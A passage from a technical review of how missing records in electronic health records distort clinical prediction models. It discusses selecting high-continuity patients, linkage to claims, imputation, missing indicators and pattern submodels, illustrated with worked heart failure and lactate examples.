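Outcome data are also more complete for the selected patients. In the study by Kar and colleagues, the EHR contained less than 30% of non-fatal events among low-continuity patients but more than half among the selected ones. Many events were still missing, probably in part because the team measured continuity in the year before the prediction and outcomes in the year after it. Patients can change doctors in between, so Lin and colleagues reassess continuity every 365 days.

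Selecting on continuity in both years would let the outcome influence who is in the cohort, because the continuity algorithm gives points for encounters in the system. A patient treated there for a heart attack would be more likely to qualify than one treated elsewhere.

The heart failure example, with its 200 well-recorded and 800 poorly recorded patients, shows what selection can achieve. A developer who has only the EHR, with its missing diagnoses and outcomes, could build either of these models:

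| Model built on | Predicted risk with a diabetes code | Predicted risk without a code | Events predicted in the well-recorded group (20 occur) | Events predicted in the poorly recorded group (80 occur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.1% | 2.5% | 8 | 24 |
| Well-recorded patients only | 15.0% | 3.9% | 12 | 36 |

Selection brings the predictions closer to the truth in both groups, because fewer outcomes are missing from the development data. But the predicted risks are still too low. Even if the 200 selected patients had perfect records, the model would predict only about 52 of the 80 events in the poorly recorded group. Selection does not change the AUC, because both models rank patients with a code above those without one.

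The main drawback of selecting well-recorded patients is a smaller sample, which Kar and colleagues warn may be too small for a reliable model when the outcome is rare. The share of usable events lost can be smaller than the share of patients lost. In their training network, the top fifth of patients had 36% of the cardiovascular events recorded in the EHR, but only 16% of the deaths.

Kar and colleagues also acknowledge that findings from high-continuity patients may not apply to others. They argue that internal validity (accuracy for the patients studied) should come first, because nobody would want to apply biased results to other populations. This is a good reason to learn the relationship between risk factors and disease from good records. But a hospital using the model must still score patients with poor records, and developing the model on better records does not fill in those patients'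 missing diagnoses. In Huang and colleagues' Florida study, which is flawed, a model trained on high-continuity patients ranked low-continuity patients by risk much less accurately than a model trained on low-continuity patients did.

A hospital could instead use the model only for patients who get most of their care there. *Identifying Patients Who Are Likely to Receive Most of Their Care* explores how to find such patients at University of Washington Medicine, where less than a third of patients' hospital encounters take place within the system. Restricting the model this way avoids many misleading scores, but in the heart failure example it would leave 80 of the 100 future cases without a score.

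### How strict the selection should be

In 2025, Jin and colleagues compared stricter and looser cut-offs in a different task, estimating the effects of drugs. They studied pneumonia and major bleeding among people who took particular drugs, then repeated the analysis without the 25%, 50% or 75% of patients with the lowest continuity. In Massachusetts, event rates from the EHR alone were 44–76% too low, and excluding low-continuity patients reduced the error to 13–47%. Hazard ratios, which compare event rates between groups, were off by 3–32%, and the exclusions improved them only modestly.

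A prediction model needs event rates to set its average predicted risk and differences between patients to rank them. If the drug results carry over to prediction models, restriction should improve calibration more than the AUC, as it does in the heart failure example.

A developer can try several cut-offs instead of choosing one in advance. *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data*, guidance for a large American research database, recommends that researchers start with patients whose continuity they can establish. It then recommends adding groups with less history, such as patients with 1–23 months of earlier records or none, to see whether the estimated treatment effect changes.

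Developers could use the same sequence for a prediction model, testing each version on the same patients and reporting results by continuity level. If adding low-continuity patients improves predictions for similar patients without making them worse for the rest, there is little reason to exclude low-continuity patients.

### Whether selection favours sicker patients

Selecting patients with complete records may change who is in the cohort. In *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) applied all 65,536 possible combinations of 16 simple filters, such as requiring a laboratory test, to the EHRs of 12 million patients in seven health systems. A diagnosis was recorded for 35.0% of all patients, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one recorded drug, so a filter for one type of data also selects for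 others.

The team ran the same filters on a separate claims database of 7 million people. Most of the filters selected people who were older and more likely to be female, and they could remove many people whose data were complete, such as healthy people who have few claims because they rarely see a doctor.

Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, show why such filters also tend to select sicker patients, as Weber's group found. They studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, using the anaesthetists' rating of each patient's health. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthiest patients, and drug orders on 6.85 times as many. Any filter that requires a minimum number of results or orders will therefore favour sicker patients.

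Lin and colleagues nevertheless found that high- and low-continuity patients had similar illnesses. They compared the two groups on a comorbidity score calculated from claims. The average standardised difference was 0.02 in Massachusetts and 0.05 in North Carolina, well below the usual limit of 0.1. High-continuity patients were slightly younger and had more diabetes and high blood pressure but less dementia.

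Both findings can be true, because the researchers selected patients in different ways and measured illness with different data. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of four types of patient:

| Usual place of care | Health | Laboratory results in EHR | Vaccination in EHR | Diseases in EHR | Diseases in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This system | Sick | 12 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| This system | Healthy | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
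| Elsewhere | Sick | 2 | No | 1 | 3 |
| Elsewhere | Healthy | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

A filter that requires five laboratory results keeps only the first type, so everyone in the cohort is sick. A filter that requires a vaccination keeps the first two types. These patients average 1.5 diseases in the claims, the same as the patients it excludes. Lin's algorithm is closer to the second filter because it relies heavily on signs of routine care, although it also gives points for several diagnoses or drugs.

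How sick the selected patients look also depends on the source of the diagnoses. In the EHR, the selected patients, who have a vaccination, average 1.5 diseases and the others average 0.5. The claims show that this difference comes entirely from diagnoses missing from the EHR.

Age probably contributes too. Lin's patients were all 65 or over, and the team assumed that most people of that age see a doctor at least once a year. A population that includes young adults has many more healthy people with almost no records for a filter to remove.

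Patients with similar comorbidity scores can still differ in risk, because the scores count diagnoses and reflect little of their severity. In both networks that Kar and colleagues studied, low-continuity patients had a higher death rate. The rates were 6.8% versus 4.7% in the training network, and the difference was twofold in the validation network. Developers should therefore compare death rates as well as diagnoses before assuming that a selected cohort represents everyone.

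### Race and ethnicity in selected cohorts

Selection can also exclude some racial and ethnic groups more than others. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 filters, one at a time, to four databases with about 12 million patients in total. The effect of a filter varied greatly between databases:

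| Patients remaining after requiring | Cedars-Sinai (Los Angeles) | Columbia (New York) | All of Us | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis | 41% | 72% | 89% | 93% |
| At least one outpatient visit | 73% | 41% | Nearly 100% | 46% |
| At least one year of observation | 43% | 57% | Under 1% | 44% |
| At least six years of observation | 18% | 44% | Under 1% | 43% |

At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. At Columbia, 18 filters removed a larger share of American Indian and Alaska Native patients than of any other group. The mix of patients changed least in All of Us, which deliberately recruits people from underrepresented groups.

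These counts overstate the effect of completeness filters. Six of the 19 filters are age limits, and another keeps only living patients, so some differences reflect age or mortality. With millions of patients, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. We can also learn little about All of Us from the observation filters, because fewer than 2% of volunteers passed even the one-week version, although nearly all had an outpatient visit. The dates in that database may not measure how long doctors observed each person.

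Race was also unknown for 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia. The filters excluded these patients most often, so the racial makeup of those excluded is unclear. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend reporting the number of patients in each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering. They did not test how the filters affect risk prediction.

Algorithms that estimate continuity can also make more errors for some groups than for others. In Florida Medicaid patients, Lee and colleagues measured how often their model missed people with high continuity, meaning that the EHR captured at least 30% of their care. They then used adversarial debiasing to reduce the differences between groups. This method trains a second model to predict a patient's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. The team ran it separately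 for each comparison with white patients, using either all the predictors or only those from Lin's work.

| Comparison | Group | Missed, all predictors: before | After | Missed, Lin's predictors: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic and white | Hispanic | 60% | 46% | 52% | 25% |
| | White | 35% | 50% | 35% | 33% |
| Black and white | Black | 25% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| | White | 35% | 53% | 35% | 41% |

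When the model used all the predictors, the correction made the groups more equal partly by worsening the results for white patients. It also doubled the share of high-continuity Black patients the model missed, although the original model had missed fewer Black patients than white ones. The correction worked better for Hispanic patients with Lin's predictors, and both groups benefited. But Lee and colleagues warn that reducing missed patients can lead a model to accept more people with poor records.

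Continuity differed between groups even before the algorithm made any errors. By Lee's counts, 17% of Hispanic patients had high continuity, compared with 25% of white patients and 28% of Black patients. If the error rates measured with all the predictors held for everyone in these counts, the original model would correctly select about 7% of Hispanic patients and 16% of white patients. The corrected model would correctly select 9% of Hispanic patients and 13% of white patients.

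Correcting the algorithm therefore leaves much of the gap, because it cannot change where people receive care. The pattern varies by location. In the Louisiana data, Hispanic patients had the highest proportion with high continuity.

Weighting can partly restore the original mix of patients. If selection keeps 7% of Hispanic patients and 16% of white patients, a developer can count each selected Hispanic patient more than twice as heavily as each selected white patient. This assumes that the selected Hispanic patients resemble those who were left out, and it makes the results depend more on a small number of people.

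### Linking to claims and information exchanges

Linkage fills gaps in a hospital's records rather than avoiding them by selecting well-recorded patients. Besides claims, a hospital can use a health information exchange, an organisation or network through which separate providers share clinical records. Unlike claims, these records may include test results and notes.

In the earlier study of Florida Medicare patients with diabetes, Lee and colleagues found that the EHR recorded a long-term blood sugar test for only 54% of the patients who had one according to claims. Linking the claims would show that the other 46% had been tested, but usually not whether their blood sugar was high.

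Claims have gaps and errors of their own. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* explains that claims can omit services that providers cannot bill for and diagnoses that don't affect payment. Claims also give providers a reason to make patients appear sicker than they are. A model built on linked data may learn these billing habits along with the missing diagnoses.

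### How much linkage improves prediction

Lin's preliminary results, described earlier, are the clearest measure of the gain. Adding claims data raised the comorbidity score's AUC by 0.24 in the quarter of patients with the lowest continuity and by 0.03 in the quarter with the highest. These figures are for an existing score, and a model developed on a hospital's own records might gain less if it already makes good use of age and test results.

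Other studies give only indirect evidence. At Johns Hopkins, *Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes* used claims to identify hospital and emergency admissions both inside and outside the system. A second analysis used predictors and outcomes from the EHR alone, with similar results overall. But it predicted only admissions to Johns Hopkins, and it covered a much larger group of about 200,000 patients because they no longer needed claims data to be included. Because both the patients and the outcomes differed, comparing the two analyses cannot show how much claims improve prediction.

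*Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* reports that 47% of readmitted patients went to outside facilities within 30 days of their first stay. The researchers thought that sparse data on these patients might have weakened their model. They pointed to a VA model that used records from many hospitals and had an AUC of 0.82. However, the VA study's sample size (198,460 patients) or patient mix could also explain that result.

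Developers have built many models on exchange data. The review *Advancing Health Information Exchange* lists models that predict emergency visits, heart failure, insomnia and the need for depression care, among other outcomes. Half of the studies used data from a single state, so they provide little evidence about exchanges elsewhere.

*A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* (Havlik, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) used Montana's statewide exchange to predict psychiatric emergencies among one practice's patients. An exchange is especially useful here because patients in crisis often go to a hospital emergency department, and an outpatient practice's own records may not include those visits. The study aimed to compare a locally trained model with general-purpose risk scores. That comparison cannot measure the benefit of the exchange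 data, because doing so would require testing the same model with and without the outside records.

### Consent, cost, delay and insurance

Privacy is a major obstacle to linkage. Kar and colleagues note that linking records could identify patients or expose confidential information, and that many data use agreements prohibit it. Consent rules can also create new gaps in the data. If an exchange shares mental health records only for patients who explicitly agree, a missing depression code may mean either that the patient is not depressed or that they did not agree to share their records.

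Linking every record also takes staff time, legal agreements and technical work. A hospital can reduce this work by focusing on its weakest data. Lin and colleagues suggest linking selectively to pharmacy or claims data, because drugs are often missing even from good records. In the best-recorded tenth of North Carolina patients, the EHR captured 75% of conditions but only 54% of drugs.

Claims also arrive late, because a provider must submit a bill and the insurer must process it. If claims take 90 days to arrive and the model looks back over one year, about a quarter of the outside history will be missing when the model runs, including the most recent and often most relevant events. A model developed on old claims, which have all had time to arrive, would not have learned from records with this gap. Developers can avoid the mismatch by removing claims from the 90 days before each prediction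 date in the development data.

People without insurance have no claims to link, and studies usually exclude those who lose and regain cover. Linkage can therefore also select for patients with more complete records. In their Medicaid study, Lee and colleagues warn that at hospitals serving many uninsured patients, missing or unlinkable care may be more common and more closely related to ethnicity. A health information exchange can include uninsured patients, but only if they receive care from a participating provider.

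### When linked records are unavailable at the time of prediction

Researchers often link records for a single study, while the hospital's live system still uses the EHR alone. The next table shows the consequences for all 1,000 patients in the heart failure example. The linked data are complete, and the AUC uses the true outcomes.

| Predictors during development | Outcomes during development | Predictors when the model runs | AUC | Events predicted (100 occur) |
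|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR alone | EHR alone | EHR alone | 0.572 | 32 |
| Linked | Linked | EHR alone | 0.572 | 70 |
| EHR alone | Linked | EHR alone | 0.572 | 100 |
| Linked | Linked | Linked | 0.700 | 100 |

The AUC improves only when the linked diagnoses are available at the time of prediction. The model in the second row predicts too few events because it treats a missing code in the live EHR as if the EHR were complete.

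The third row shows a better use of a one-off linkage. The developer takes the predictors from the EHR, as the live system will receive them, and uses the linked records only to find the outcomes. The total number of predicted events is then correct, although the model still predicts slightly too many in the well-recorded group (23 instead of 20) and too few in the other (77 instead of 80).

If a hospital can obtain outside records when the model runs, but only for some patients, it should start with those whose records are poorest. In the example, completing the records of 200 of the 800 poorly recorded patients, chosen at random, would raise the AUC from 0.572 to 0.602. Doing the same for the 200 well-recorded patients would raise it only to 0.580. An estimate of continuity can therefore help a hospital decide which patients' outside records to request first, even if it never uses the estimate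 to exclude anyone.

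## Building models that account for missing information

If a hospital cannot obtain outside records, it can still build a model that allows for the gaps. The choice of method depends on whether the gaps are visible in the data. Most methods for missing data require missing values to be identifiable, so they can handle an unmeasured lactate level, which leaves a blank cell, but not an unrecorded diabetes diagnosis, which leaves the same zero as not having diabetes.

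### Imputation, missing indicators and pattern submodels

Suppose 1,000 intensive care patients have the same age, blood pressure and other routine data. Doctors measured lactate in half of them, choosing those who looked sicker in ways the data do not show. The table includes the true lactate levels of the unmeasured patients, which a real developer would not know.

| | Measured | Not measured | All patients |
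|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| High lactate | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Risk of death with high lactate | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Risk of death with normal lactate | 12% | 8.5% | 10% |
| Overall risk of death | 20.8% | 11.2% | 16% |

Imputation replaces each blank with an estimate. The simplest version uses the most common value (here "normal") or, for a numerical predictor, the mean. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other data. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values at random for each blank, producing several completed datasets. The developer fits a model to each and combines the results. In the example, 40% of measured patients have high lactate, so about 40% of the unmeasured patients have a high value in each completed dataset.

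A missing indicator is an extra predictor that equals 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is not. The developer replaces each missing value with a fixed number, such as zero, and the weight on the indicator adjusts the predicted risk for patients with missing values.

Pattern submodels are separate models for each combination of available predictors. The example needs two, one with lactate for measured patients and one without it for the rest. Mertens (2026) shows in *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels* that these submodels are equivalent to an indicator model with extra interaction terms, which allow age, for instance, to have a different effect in measured and unmeasured patients. Because the patients here do not differ in age or anything else, both methods make the same predictions.

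| Method | High lactate | Normal lactate | Not measured | Deaths predicted if doctors start testing everyone (160 occur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk at this hospital | 34% | 12% | 11.2% | – |
| Fill in "normal" | 34% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 183 |
| Multiple imputation, ignoring the outcome | 22.6% | 11.6% | 16.0% | 149 |
| Missing indicator or pattern submodels | 34% | 12% | 11.2% | 186 |

The indicator and the submodels are exactly right for all three groups. Multiple imputation does worst because it assumes that unmeasured patients resemble measured ones. It also assigns high lactate to some patients who do not have it, which makes high lactate look less dangerous. It would do better if the patients' other data helped predict their lactate.

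But the indicator's advantage depends on doctors continuing to choose patients for testing in the same way. If they start testing everyone, the indicator model predicts 26 too many deaths, because it learned the risks of high and normal lactate from patients who looked unusually sick.

Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two risks a model could estimate for a patient who was not tested. The first uses only the recorded values and is 16% in this example. The second also uses the fact that no doctor ordered the test and is 11.2%. They also describe a patient with a head injury who may be unable to say whether they take blood thinners, so a missing answer is a warning sign.

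With enough data, pattern submodels can estimate the second kind of risk correctly whatever the reason for the missing values, which makes them attractive at the hospital where the data come from. At a hospital with different testing habits, this risk may differ even for identical patients. The first kind of risk depends less on local habits, but Catoire and colleagues explain that it may be impossible to estimate when the chance of a measurement depends on unrecorded values.

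### Using the same method from development to use

Each method requires something different when the model scores a new patient:

| Method | What the hospital needs when the model runs |
|---|---|
| Mean or most common value | The stored value from the development data |
| Last value carried forward | An earlier measurement for the same patient |
| Regression imputation | A saved equation for each predictor that may be missing |
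| Multiple imputation | Saved imputation models or the development data, and enough computing power |
| Missing indicator | A record of which values are missing |
| Pattern submodels | A separate model for each combination of available predictors |

Multiple imputation is widely recommended in medical research but awkward to use at the bedside, because statisticians normally include the outcome in the imputation and the outcome is not yet known when the model runs. They include it because leaving it out weakens the estimated link between predictor and outcome, as in the table above.

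Software limitations are another obstacle. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) note that most imputation packages cannot save a fitted imputation model and apply it to new patients. One workaround is to add the new patient to the development data and repeat the whole imputation. But this was too slow for their dataset of about 50,000 rows, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from holding another institution's development data.

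Teams therefore often use one method of handling missing data to build a model and another to run it. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) tested which combinations work by simulating 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation. One of the two predictors was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. A combination counted as compatible if the model performed almost as well in use as the true model would, and if the validation correctly estimated the model's performance in use.

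The right combination depended on whether the model would have to score patients with missing values:

- If users must enter every predictor, developers should build and validate the model on complete data or with multiple imputation that includes the outcome. This worked in most scenarios, but every method gave biased results when missingness depended on both the missing value and the outcome.
- If users may leave predictors blank, developers should use the same method for development, validation and use. Other combinations mainly harmed calibration.

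In the lactate example, a hospital that used the model built with multiple imputation but filled in "normal" for every unmeasured patient would predict 138 deaths instead of 160. Tsvetanova and colleagues point out a real case of this mismatch in QRISK, the British model of cardiovascular risk. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the version in use fills in average values. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that such a tool should ideally have separate models for patients with complete and incomplete data.

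Errors in estimated performance depended mainly on how the validation team handled missing data, whatever method the developers had used. A hospital that tests someone else's model should therefore handle missing values the way it plans to handle them in practice. In some scenarios, the reason for missing values differed between development and validation, as might happen when a model moves to another hospital. Refitting the imputation models on the new data reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them.

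The team repeated the comparison with 6,600 lung surgery patients, of whom 204 died within 90 days. Regression and multiple imputation gave similar estimates of performance, so using one in place of the other did little harm. Validating with average values, complete cases or submodels gave quite different estimates. The registry had already removed any variable missing in more than 20% of patients, so the differences could be larger in ordinary hospital data.

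Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend regression imputation or pattern submodels for models that must accept missing values, because developers can publish the equations without sharing patient data. However, their samples were far larger than most hospitals could provide, and large samples favour pattern submodels.

### Comparisons in hospital data

Missing indicators predicted bloodstream infections slightly better than two kinds of imputation in a Belgian study. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, used 30,862 episodes in which patients had a tube in a large vein, 970 of which led to an infection. Each day, they predicted infections over the next seven days. The mean AUC was 0.782 with missing indicators, 0.776 with the median or most common value, and 0.768 with regression imputation. Adding indicators to an imputation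 model based on each patient's earlier measurements gave the highest mean AUC, 0.783.

These differences are small, and the study was not designed to test whether they would hold at another hospital. The team split admissions at random within one hospital over two years, so testing habits were the same in the training and validation data. Gao and colleagues warn that these habits change. For example, doctors at the hospital rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of the predictors, after 2017, so a missing ciclosporin value would then be much less informative about a patient than it was in the development data.

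Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, also found that accounting for why tests were missing helped. They predicted sudden deterioration in 105,198 hospital stays at Duke University. Of the 12 laboratory tests, five were missing about half the time and seven about 90% of the time. They tried filling each gap with the middle of the normal range, on the assumption that doctors skip tests they expect to be normal. They also tried sorting results into "low", "normal", "high" and "unknown", and letting a neural network learn a numerical code for a missing value.

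The "unknown" category and the learned code worked best in a neural network that followed patients over time. In simpler models, carrying the last result forward worked best, with a normal value used if there was no earlier result. These comparisons also used training and test patients from the same hospital.

Digitale and colleagues left out indicators for missing values because changes in clinical practice can make them unreliable. They studied 1,220 periods on a ventilator among 886 children in intensive care. They filled every gap in the data, then deleted values in different ways to produce 300 incomplete datasets. Carrying the last value forward generally gave the best predictions, and the number of missing values affected performance more than the reason they were missing. Gradient boosting models that accept missing values directly also did reasonably well, although they may learn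 local testing patterns.

The complete dataset may have favoured carrying values forward, because the team had filled many of the original gaps from neighbouring measurements. Carrying values forward still did well when the team checked only values present in the original data. It suits intensive care, where staff repeat measurements every few hours, but it cannot recover a diabetes diagnosis that was never in the hospital's record.

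Pattern submodels can fail when there are few patients. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026) predicted hospital stays from ten measures of the strain that stress puts on the body. Their 707 patients had 16 combinations of missing measures, with 1 to 243 patients in each. Only 117 patients had a hospital stay, an average of about seven per combination.

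When the team tested the submodels on the same patients they had used to build them, the AUC was 0.72, the highest of any method. In cross-validation, it fell to 0.60 for random forests, and for logistic regression the submodels had the lowest AUC of all. The calibration slopes were close to 0, so the predicted risks were almost unrelated to who was hospitalized. The AUCs for simple summaries, such as the share of available measures that were unhealthy, fell less. With logistic regression, they went from 0.62–0.63 in the full sample to 0.60–0.61 in cross-validation.

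Even in a model with three predictors, a combination of missing values can be too rare for developers to fit a submodel for it. In one of Mertens's simulated settings, both incomplete predictors were missing in fewer than one patient per 1,000 on average. Mertens concludes that neither indicators nor submodels are likely to suit most problems, and prefers to average the predictions from many imputed datasets.

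Imputation methods with similar AUCs may still lead a model to flag different patients. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) found that the choice of imputation method changed which patients a sepsis model flagged in two US hospital systems. The study trained its models on data from both systems together, so it did not test how well a model trained in one system would perform in the other.

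### Why imputation can carry a bias over

In the lactate example, a developer who built a model on measured patients using only their routine data would predict a 20.8% risk for everyone. The true average is 16%. Delord calls such a gap "non-invariance" and divides it into three parts. If X is the routine data and z is a lactate level, the gap is P(death | X, measured) − P(death | X), and the parts are:

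- Explained = Σ P(death | X, z) × [P(z | X, measured) − P(z | X)]
- Residual = Σ [P(death | X, z, measured) − P(death | X, z)] × P(z | X)
- Interaction = Σ [P(death | X, z, measured) − P(death | X, z)] × [P(z | X, measured) − P(z | X)]

Each sum covers both lactate levels. The next table applies the formulas to the example, in percentage points.

| Part | Why measured patients have a higher risk | Calculation | Size |
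|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | More of them have high lactate | 0.1 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 | 2.0 |
| Residual | They are sicker even at the same lactate level | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 | 2.6 |
| Interaction | The extra risk is greater at high lactate, which is also more common among them | 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 4.8 |

Adding lactate to the model removes only the part of measured patients' extra risk that lactate explains. The interaction between measurement and lactate level is zero if measured patients have the same extra risk at every level, which Delord mostly assumes.

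Imputation does not remove the gap. Suppose the developer adds lactate to the model and imputes it for the unmeasured patients using the measured ones. The imputation gives 40% of the unmeasured patients a high value, and the model assigns a risk of 34% to those patients and 12% to the rest. Their average predicted risk is 0.4 × 34% + 0.6 × 12% = 20.8%, the same as before, although their true risk is 11.2%. The error is 9.6 points among unmeasured patients, or 4.8 points across all patients. Delord proves that imputing a predictor always gives the same error as leaving it out when the imputation uses the distribution of values in measured patients.

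As described earlier, this kind of gap arises only when doctors respond to signs of illness that the model lacks. Delord proposes four checks for it:

1. Test whether the model's own predictors affect who gets the measurement. If they do, measurement is selective, but this alone does no harm.
2. Test whether other signs of illness also affect who gets it. If they do, the model may not apply to unmeasured patients.
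3. Among measured patients, test whether the result improves predictions.
4. Apply the model built on measured patients to the unmeasured ones, and compare their average predicted risk with the share who had the outcome.

In the intensive care data described earlier, lactate measurement failed all four checks. Arterial blood gas sampling and mechanical ventilation both affected who had a lactate test; 78.1% of patients with a measurement were ventilated, compared with 44.1% of those without. A one-unit increase in the logarithm of lactate multiplied the odds of death by 1.65. The model overestimated risk for unmeasured patients by about two percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17), and imputation changed this by only 0.05 points (−0.23 to 0.29), as expected from the proof.

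Delord also simulated 1,000 datasets of 2,000 patients for each of several ways of choosing whom to test. When the choice depended only on the model's predictors, the error was practically zero. When the choice depended on another sign of illness, the error was 5.25 points without the extra test and 5.28 points after imputation. Even using the true test results left an error of 2.79 points, because the test captured only part of the illness that had prompted doctors to order it.

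Many hospitals could carry out the fourth check because it requires outcomes for unmeasured patients but not their test results. If it reveals an error, Delord recommends recalibrating the model separately for measured and unmeasured patients. A single correction cannot fix errors that differ between the two groups. The effects on the AUC remain unstudied.

A similar error could arise if a hospital marked the missing diagnoses of low-continuity patients as blank and imputed them from high-continuity patients. The low-continuity patients in Kar's study had a higher death rate, so a model using the imputed diagnoses might underestimate their risk.

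### Predicting the next test as well as survival

Instead of only using the timing of tests as a predictor, a model can learn to predict it. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, developed a neural network called DeepJoint that does this in three steps:

1. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, takes in each set of laboratory results, which tests were missing, and the time since the previous set. It condenses them into a short list of numbers.
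2. Three smaller networks use that list to predict when the next tests will take place, which tests they will include, and how long the patient will survive.
3. Training reduces the errors on all three tasks together, so the list has to contain information about both the patient's health and the pattern of testing.

The reason to expect better transportability is an earlier theorem about networks that learn several tasks. If a small change in the inputs affects the tasks in unrelated ways, the expected change in the model's error is proportional to 1/√M, where M is the number of tasks. With three tasks, it would be about 58% of the change for a single task. But the theorem applies only to extremely small changes. Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small, so they offer the theorem as an intuition for why the method might help.

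They tested the model on 31,692 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, an older version of the hospital dataset used in several studies above. The models used laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict survival after that. To study a change in testing habits, the team trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends. They compared the results with those of models trained on weekend patients, using equal numbers of training patients. These are the C-indices over the whole follow-up:

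| Model | Ordinary random split | Trained on weekdays, tested on weekends | Trained and tested on weekends | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.739 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.011 |
| Timing and missing indicators as inputs only | 0.744 | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.011 |
| Last results and number of tests | 0.748 | 0.687 | 0.703 | 0.017 |
| Test results alone, ignoring timing and missingness | 0.727 | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.016 |

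The model that used the number of tests did best on a random split but lost performance when it was moved from weekdays to weekends. Models that ignored timing and missingness also lost performance, so leaving this information out may not make a model more transportable, as some developers hope.

The evidence that DeepJoint is more transportable than the model that used timing and missingness indicators only as inputs is weak. The two models had the same overall transfer loss. DeepJoint's loss was lower for 30-day survival (0.013 compared with 0.021), but the standard deviations were about 0.01. Versions of DeepJoint that predicted only the timing or only the choice of tests had overall losses of 0.013 and 0.015, no better than the simpler model.

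The transfer loss is also imperfect because it ignores the direction of the change. It averages absolute differences over repeated samples of patients, so random variation alone keeps it above zero. DeepJoint's transfer loss was 0.011 even though the model performed equally well after either kind of training.

The shift between weekday and weekend patients was also mild. All the patients were in one hospital, and each had all 21 tests at least once. Weekday patients had an average of 3.3 glucose tests in the first 24 hours, for example, and weekend patients had 2.5. Weekend patients also had a higher death rate, so the groups differed in more than testing habits. The study cannot show how DeepJoint would perform for patients whose histories are mostly in other hospitals' records.

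### Record continuity as a predictor

None of these methods can detect an invisible gap on its own, but a developer can give the model information about which patients are likely to have one. In the heart failure example, the model can then predict the true risks for patients without a diabetes code, 6.4% for those with a full record and 9.0% for those with a thin one, instead of 8.6% for all of them.

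This raises the pooled AUC from 0.572 to 0.590. The AUC within each group stays the same, so the whole gain comes from comparisons between the groups. A poorly recorded case now ranks above a well-recorded non-case 85% of the time, up from 50%. But a well-recorded case now ranks above a poorly recorded non-case 47% of the time, down from 72%.

The model also needs an interaction between continuity and the code. Without it, a logistic regression would predict a risk of 22% for well-recorded patients with the code and 27% for poorly recorded patients with the code, although the true risk is 25% in both groups. Fitting a separate model for each continuity group solves this in the same way as pattern submodels.

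Better calibration can improve decisions even when the AUC barely changes. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 8%, they would treat everyone using the model without continuity, for a net benefit of 0.022. Using the model with continuity, they would not treat well-recorded patients without a code, and the net benefit would rise to 0.024.

However, patients at another hospital may have thin records for a different reason. Suppose a second hospital captures 80% of diabetes diagnoses for all its patients, and 800 of its 1,000 patients have thin records only because they are healthy and rarely see a doctor. Of these 800, 3% will be hospitalized with heart failure, compared with 10% of the other 200. A model with the diabetes code alone has an AUC of 0.660. Adding the continuity rule from the first hospital lowers it to 0.602, because the model then ranks healthy people with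 thin records as higher risk than sicker people with full ones.

Incomplete outcomes can cause the same mistake within a single hospital. The EHR in the example misses more heart failure stays among patients with thin records, so these patients will seem to be at lower risk in a model trained on its outcomes. Among patients without a diabetes code, the model will predict a risk of 3.9% for those with full records and 2.3% for those with thin ones, the reverse of the true order.

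| Predictors | Outcomes used in training | AUC on true outcomes | AUC on EHR outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes code | Either | 0.572 | 0.597 |
| Diabetes code and continuity | Complete | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| Diabetes code and continuity | EHR alone | 0.554 | 0.631 |

If the hospital judged the three models by the outcomes in its own EHR, it would choose the worst one. A developer who wants to use continuity as a predictor therefore needs to train and test the model on outcomes from linked claims or another more complete source.

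## Adjusting a finished model to a less complete population

A hospital that adopts a finished model can adjust it to its own patients instead of building a new one. If the hospital has no outcome data, it can compare its patients' recorded predictors with those of the patients used to develop the model. If it knows which patients had the outcome, it can correct the predicted risks directly or re-estimate the model's weights. None of these adjustments recovers a missing diagnosis, so they improve calibration more than ranking.

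### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes the development patients resemble the target patients by counting some of them more heavily than others. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, describe a version that needs no target outcomes:

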